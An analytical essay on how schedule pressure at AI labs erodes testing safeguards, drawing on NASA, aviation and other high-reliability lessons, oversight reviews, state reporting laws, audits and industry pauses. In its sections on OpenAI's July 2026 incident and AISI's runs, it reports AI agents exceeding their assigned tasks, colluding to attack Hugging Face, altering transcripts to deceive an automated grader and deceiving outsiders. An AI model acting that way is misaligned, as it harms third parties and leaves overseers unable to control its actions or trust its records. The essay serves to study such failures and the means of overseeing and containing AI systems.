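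OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, divided similar decisions among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. The people who could reject a safeguard were therefore also responsible for the company's schedule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy.

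The progress reports are better evidence that the remedies have spread than that they work. In August OpenAI required monitoring of models' reasoning in training and tests that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it monitored all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The wider coverage closes the gap that left the July tests unmonitored, but it doesn't show how many attacks the monitors catch.

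### An authority with no duty to the schedule

NASA's experience with the shuttle *Columbia* is a well-documented test of whether an independent authority can resist schedule pressure. By 2002 the International Space Station was far over budget, and NASA had committed to launching a key module on February 19, 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date in days, hours, minutes and seconds.

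In October 2002, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Atlantis* struck one of its boosters. When foam had come off the same part of the tank on earlier flights, NASA had classified each known loss as an anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next flight. This time managers only assigned a study, and its due date slipped until after *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003.

Foam then hit *Columbia*'s wing during its launch. Engineers asked for images of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them. The manager who led the flight's oversight team was also due to help prepare the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if foam proved a serious problem. *Columbia* broke up during its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the 2004 date had influenced many decisions before the flight, and might well have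 influenced how managers handled both foam strikes.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety program, created after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. In that program, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement can choose only among options that an independent engineering authority finds acceptable. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the program.

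NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, and soon reorganized it to work through the engineering and safety offices at its centers, with funding separate from the projects. It was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching *Discovery* until NASA had redesigned more of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would add schedule pressure later. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely.

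Independent funding helped the safety officials' objection reach the person who made the final decision, though it did not let them make that decision themselves. In 2003 the engineers' worries about *Columbia* had stalled well below NASA's top management. The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without a fatal accident, but 22 flights are too few to prove that the reform worked. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68 percent.

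OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, so it is closer to NASA's arrangement in 2006 than to the board's proposal. If a lab followed the board's advice, people whose budgets and promotions do not depend on release dates would decide on waivers. They could also approve restarts. Zinner asks whether a lab that has lost control should decide alone when to try again. Even if it does, it can give the decision to people outside the team whose tests are on hold.

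An organization under pressure could still weaken such an office by controlling its appointments or withholding information from it. To avoid the weakness of NASA's safety office before *Challenger*, an authority at an AI lab would need its own computing power and direct access to the test environments.

### High-reliability organizations

According to high-reliability theory, safety comes from everyday habits across the organization. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with unusually few accidents. These organizations included Navy aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and a Californian utility with a nuclear plant. Staff trained constantly and checked one another's work. In an emergency, authority passed from the highest-ranking person to whoever knew most about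 the problem.

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed such findings into five habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to frontline work, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise. In one of their examples, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Aircraft already in the air had to land on shore while the crew searched for it. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

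The evidence for the theory comes mainly from close observation of a few organizations that researchers chose because they seemed to perform well. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not establish that the habits caused the good records. The US nuclear weapons system had never had an accidental detonation, but Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a long series of near misses. The system's record had depended on luck as well as good practice.

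The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued that the organizations in the original studies also had unusual advantages. Their technology was well understood and changed slowly, so staff could learn what normal operation looked like. In AI testing, each new model can change the hazard. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can also stop flying when conditions are bad. The original organizations did not have to beat a rival to market either, so the theory provides little evidence on whether these habits last when speed is rewarded.

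In the spring of 2026, before any of the lapses became public, Anthropic was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use, flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty, and reinstated those only after repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

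Anthropic stopped part of its production during a commercial race, without a public accident forcing it to. But it admits that its security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Its staff were working hard on the hazards they knew about while Irregular's environments still had an open path to the internet.

### Blameless reviews and rewards for reporting

These habits depend on people reporting problems, including their own mistakes. In a blameless review, investigators ask why an action made sense to the person who took it instead of looking for someone to punish. Google and other software companies review outages this way. In its July disclosure, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

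Some of the evidence for this approach comes from hospitals. In a 1996 study of nursing units, Amy Edmondson expected better teams to make fewer medication errors, but found they had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors. A lab that improves its reporting should therefore expect the number of known problems to rise at first, and a manager who rewards low numbers would undo the improvement.

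Pilots have a more formal kind of protection. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US pilots. NASA itself has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI lab could similarly have an office outside the research teams receive reports, and promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes. A written promise would be especially useful at OpenAI, where former employees say the October dismissals left colleagues afraid to speak.

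Removing the penalty may not be enough if a lab promotes people mainly for finishing projects. Someone who reports a fault still delays the team and gains nothing. Paying for each report would encourage trivial ones, but a public commendation like the one on the *Carl Vinson* takes little money or effort.

A blameless review could also excuse executives who made bad decisions. But investigators can avoid punishing an engineer who missed a network setting and still find out who refused to pay for monitoring. They need to record the reasoning in both cases.

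OpenAI promised in August to continue reviewing the processes and working practices behind its slow response. Its technical report says that early signals could have led to an earlier response, but the summary published the same day says that they should have. The company does not appear to have published the results of its process review, and its October report concentrates on containment. In a blameless review, OpenAI could publish the employees' reasoning, which Mowshowitz found missing from the August report, without naming anyone.

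### When controls make tests slower and less realistic

Tighter controls can make a test misleading by denying a model resources that a real attacker would have. Suppose a lab adds protections to any model that solves at least half of its cyber tasks, and a model solves 60 percent with internet access but only 45 percent without it. If the lab tested the model only without internet access, it would release the model without the added protections. The resulting harm could affect far more people than a containment lapse would.

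The controls also take time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, were still on hold. Researchers waiting for approval may be tempted to describe a risky experiment as routine or move it to a less restricted system. In Rasmussen's terms, a control that makes safe work harder strengthens the push toward the boundary. Anthropic is building controls that prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which should remove one way around the rules.

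Labs can keep much of a test's realism without fully opening the network. They can load tools and documents into the test environment in advance. AISI is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges to limit what agents can reach while preserving realism. When an outside test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

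A lab could also measure how much realism the open internet adds by running most tests on a closed network and a small sample on an open one, with people watching throughout. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. At that rate, about 82 of 1,000 open runs would include unsanctioned actions, compared with about 4 of 50. Fifty runs are enough to detect a large difference in performance, but not a small one. If the models did about as well without the internet, the lab could keep the network closed with little loss.

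The delays may be harder to reduce, because someone has to review each request for an exception. Most research teams will probably ask for permission to fetch live web pages if OpenAI can approve the request within an hour. But if approval takes two weeks, some will look for a way to avoid asking, and the records will include only the teams that asked.

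## Outside investigators, reporting laws and agreements to slow down

Even a safety office with its own budget answers to executives who are also responsible for the release date. People outside the company lose nothing when a test runs late, so they may be able to defend a safeguard that insiders would give up. But they must first be able to find out what happened, and companies control most of the evidence.

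### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside review of the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at the company. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. They took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

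They found that about 700 agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks and worked together on the attack.

OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the effect of the benchmark. None concerned what OpenAI's staff knew or why they acted as they did. The questions did not cover the decision to let a test continue on June 27 or the restart on July 7, although both fell within the review period. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The review is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it could not establish whether production pressure played a part.

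The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, and the final collection held about 1,300. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 percent of the logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' computing environments. This explanation is more innocent, but it still leaves the activity in those gaps unexamined.

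About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. To review the transcripts in time, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which most of the remaining agents had run on. The model made errors and often adopted the agents' viewpoint. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

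OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so one LessWrong commenter's objection to Wijk and colleagues' report, that no other industry would call such a review independent, seems too harsh. But investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

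Anthropic kept even more control over a METR review of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company could veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check it against other records. Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access, and the reviewers expect different terms next time.

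### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had set out a more ambitious plan in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehavior by agents. Independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst cases, or at least review it in depth. They would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

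| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

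METR's plan concentrates on the models and would reveal much more about why they misbehaved. To find out why managers left a test unmonitored, an investigator would also need e-mails, staffing plans and the record of who approved each restart.

Congress is better placed to obtain those. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Hawley also invited Sam Altman to a hearing on September 30, but Altman declined, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. A Senate committee can subpoena a witness who declines an invitation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, argues that the government should look for systemic failures, with new regulation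 in mind. But a congressional inquiry is also political, and a committee may lose interest before it has read the documents.

### How aviation investigates accidents

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared OpenAI's review to a plane crash investigation whose scope was limited by the manufacturer. He said the public would be furious about such an investigation. Kahn, who reports the comparison, wants a regulator that can force AI companies to hand over evidence.

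In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so it would not answer to the department that oversees aviation. The board can subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board's own staff write the analysis. The board looks for causes rather than legal fault, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An investigation often takes one to two years.

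The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it made recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board later judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’* (Ryan, 2026). An investigator that has no budget to defend and needs no invitation can at least say publicly that a response is inadequate. METR could not have judged OpenAI's repairs, because its agreement excluded them.

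Confidential reporting is meant to catch problems before they cause an accident that has to be investigated. The US system for pilots, which NASA runs, grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

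The lapses at Irregular were similar in that four labs ran into the same problem separately. Nobody recognized the January attack at the time, so a reporting system could not have passed it on then. But Google kept its own incidents private for weeks after learning of them. A shared system would have let Irregular's other customers learn from those incidents during those weeks, without naming Google.

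The comparison with aviation has limits because a containment lapse may leave no trace outside a company's own logs, whereas a crashed airliner is impossible to hide and carries recorders built to survive the crash. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents never become public. An AI investigation board would therefore need a law requiring companies to report incidents, so that it knows when to start an investigation.

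### Is a lapse during testing reportable?

Several US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report.

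Neither law exempts internal testing as such. California requires reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the same requirement.

The obstacle is the definition of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds that depend on harm:

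- access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the 2026 lapses is known to have injured anyone or caused damage close to that amount.

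The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not require harm, and it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it.

| Lapse | Known deaths or injuries | Deception of the developer | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July incident | None | Arguable | Uncertain |
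| Tests in Irregular's environments | None | No public evidence | Probably not |
| AISI's July runs | None | Agents deceived outsiders | Probably not |

The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI's agents altered some of their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the investigators found that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. Lawyers could dispute whether a grader counts as monitoring and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. The duty to report falls on developers, so it does not cover outside testers such as Irregular, although any member of the public may submit a report.

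This gap was partly deliberate, since an amendment narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The change spares companies and officials many minor reports, but it also excludes many near misses, which can reveal problems before they cause harm. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies the same problem at the national level, where lawmakers have yet to decide how to handle serious testing incidents that do not threaten imminent catastrophe. New York probably shares the gap, because its final law adopts some of California's key definitions (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

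Even a broader definition would not settle when the clock starts. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that New York's 72 hours run from the moment a company determines that an incident has occurred. If both laws had been in force and had covered OpenAI's lapse, the New York deadline would have depended on when OpenAI made that determination.

| If the clock had started | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
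|---|---|---|
| Around May 26, when a team saw forbidden internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27, when responders traced the network scan | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 20, when OpenAI linked its tests to the breach | July 23 | August 4 |

If the reporting period began on June 27, New York's deadline would have fallen a week before the tests restarted, and California's would have fallen during the attack. If it began on July 20, neither law would have sped up disclosure, because OpenAI announced its role the next day. The date staff recognize an incident matters more than the length of the deadline, and a company under pressure has a reason to recognize it late.

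### Audits and lawsuits

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but they write those summaries themselves.

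Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A duty to report depends on someone noticing an incident, whereas an auditor with enough access could find that a test environment lacks monitoring before a model exploits the gap.

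How well outside auditing works may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a test environment, so an AI auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits might have even more room to be generous.

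Fines give companies only a modest reason to comply. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

Damages could cost much more. Hawley argued at the hearing that a company whose AI breaks something should pay for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which means nobody would have to prove intent or carelessness. The safeguards missing at Irregular and AISI would mostly have protected other people, and liability would make the company pay for those people's losses. But Anthropic went looking for old lapses in July, and liability might make companies more reluctant to do that unless the law reduces the penalty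 for those that come forward.

In one suit over the Hugging Face attack, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asks a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from using other people's computers without permission. The suit does not seek money. Liu reports that OpenAI calls it completely without merit. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents that OpenAI's outside reviewers had no mandate to request.

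### Pauses after an incident and before one

A pause directly reduces production pressure, at least for a while, whereas audits and reports only work around it. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the July attack and held back its largest planned runs for longer. Kahn reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped high-risk evaluations and some of its reinforcement learning.

A pause can increase the pressure afterwards if the deadlines stay the same. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests a week and could run at most 1,100. A two-week pause leaves 2,000 tests waiting. The lab can run only 100 extra tests a week, so it needs 20 weeks to catch up, and during that time its staff have no slack for unexpected problems. A lab can avoid this by dropping some of the tests or postponing the release.

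In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most recent delay, which did not follow an accident. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities, so that staff can study the model before it helps build its successor.

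Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies the course of AI development, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

For containment, however, a delay should be judged by its effect on the lab's own models, which its test environments have to hold, rather than by when dangerous capabilities arrive across the industry. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay adds as much margin as making the containment about 27 percent stronger. The engineers also get six weeks to strengthen it further. These gains last only if the lab does not work faster later to make up the lost time, and they do not improve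 containment at rival labs.

### When rivals agree to slow down

A company that delays alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors. If all the companies delay by the same amount, none falls behind. Managers who would refuse to delay alone for six weeks might therefore accept a joint delay. Kahn reports that Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" through which labs could slow down together.

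Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. On September 4, legislators from California, New York and Illinois urged the leading companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the companies' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement.

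The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, and leaders who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public, which is essentially the argument that production pressure erodes safety. The court held that under antitrust law, competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

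That ruling still allows some cooperation on safety. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and an agreement to check that a network is closed before each test would restrict competition much less than an agreement to stop training. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work does not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered questions from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

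Apart from the legal obstacles, labs cannot easily check whether a rival has stopped training, and an American agreement would not bind Chinese companies. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents run loose. If Gallego is right, China has its own reasons to want containment, but it might still reject a slower pace. A common rule on closed test networks would be easier to agree on than a slowdown, partly because it would take little time from anyone.

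### Promises a company can rewrite

Until a law or an agreement settles the matter, outsiders depend largely on what each company promises. One of the best-known promises was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which from 2023 committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards the policy required. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public safety goals and regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in October.

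Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. And if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

The last reason is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. But the change in policy does not explain the lapses at Irregular. The earliest known lapse happened in January, before the change, and the policy dealt mainly with training and release rather than with the networks used for tests. The change was not normalization of deviance either, because Anthropic made it openly and explained why.

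Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a promise that a company expects to break offers little protection, and one lab's pause would not stop the others. But some competitor will always be willing to go ahead, so the same argument would justify relaxing further commitments, with no obvious limit.

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, it voluntarily delayed its next model. The company still held back under a weaker written promise, but the delay lasts only as long as its leaders want it to.

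Law can make it harder to abandon a promise quietly. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to lie about whether they follow it. But these rules also give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A compulsory waiting period would offer more protection. If a company had to announce a weaker rule six months before relying on it, the change would come too late to help a model that was already behind schedule. California's law instead lets a developer change its framework first and publish the change up to 30 days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.
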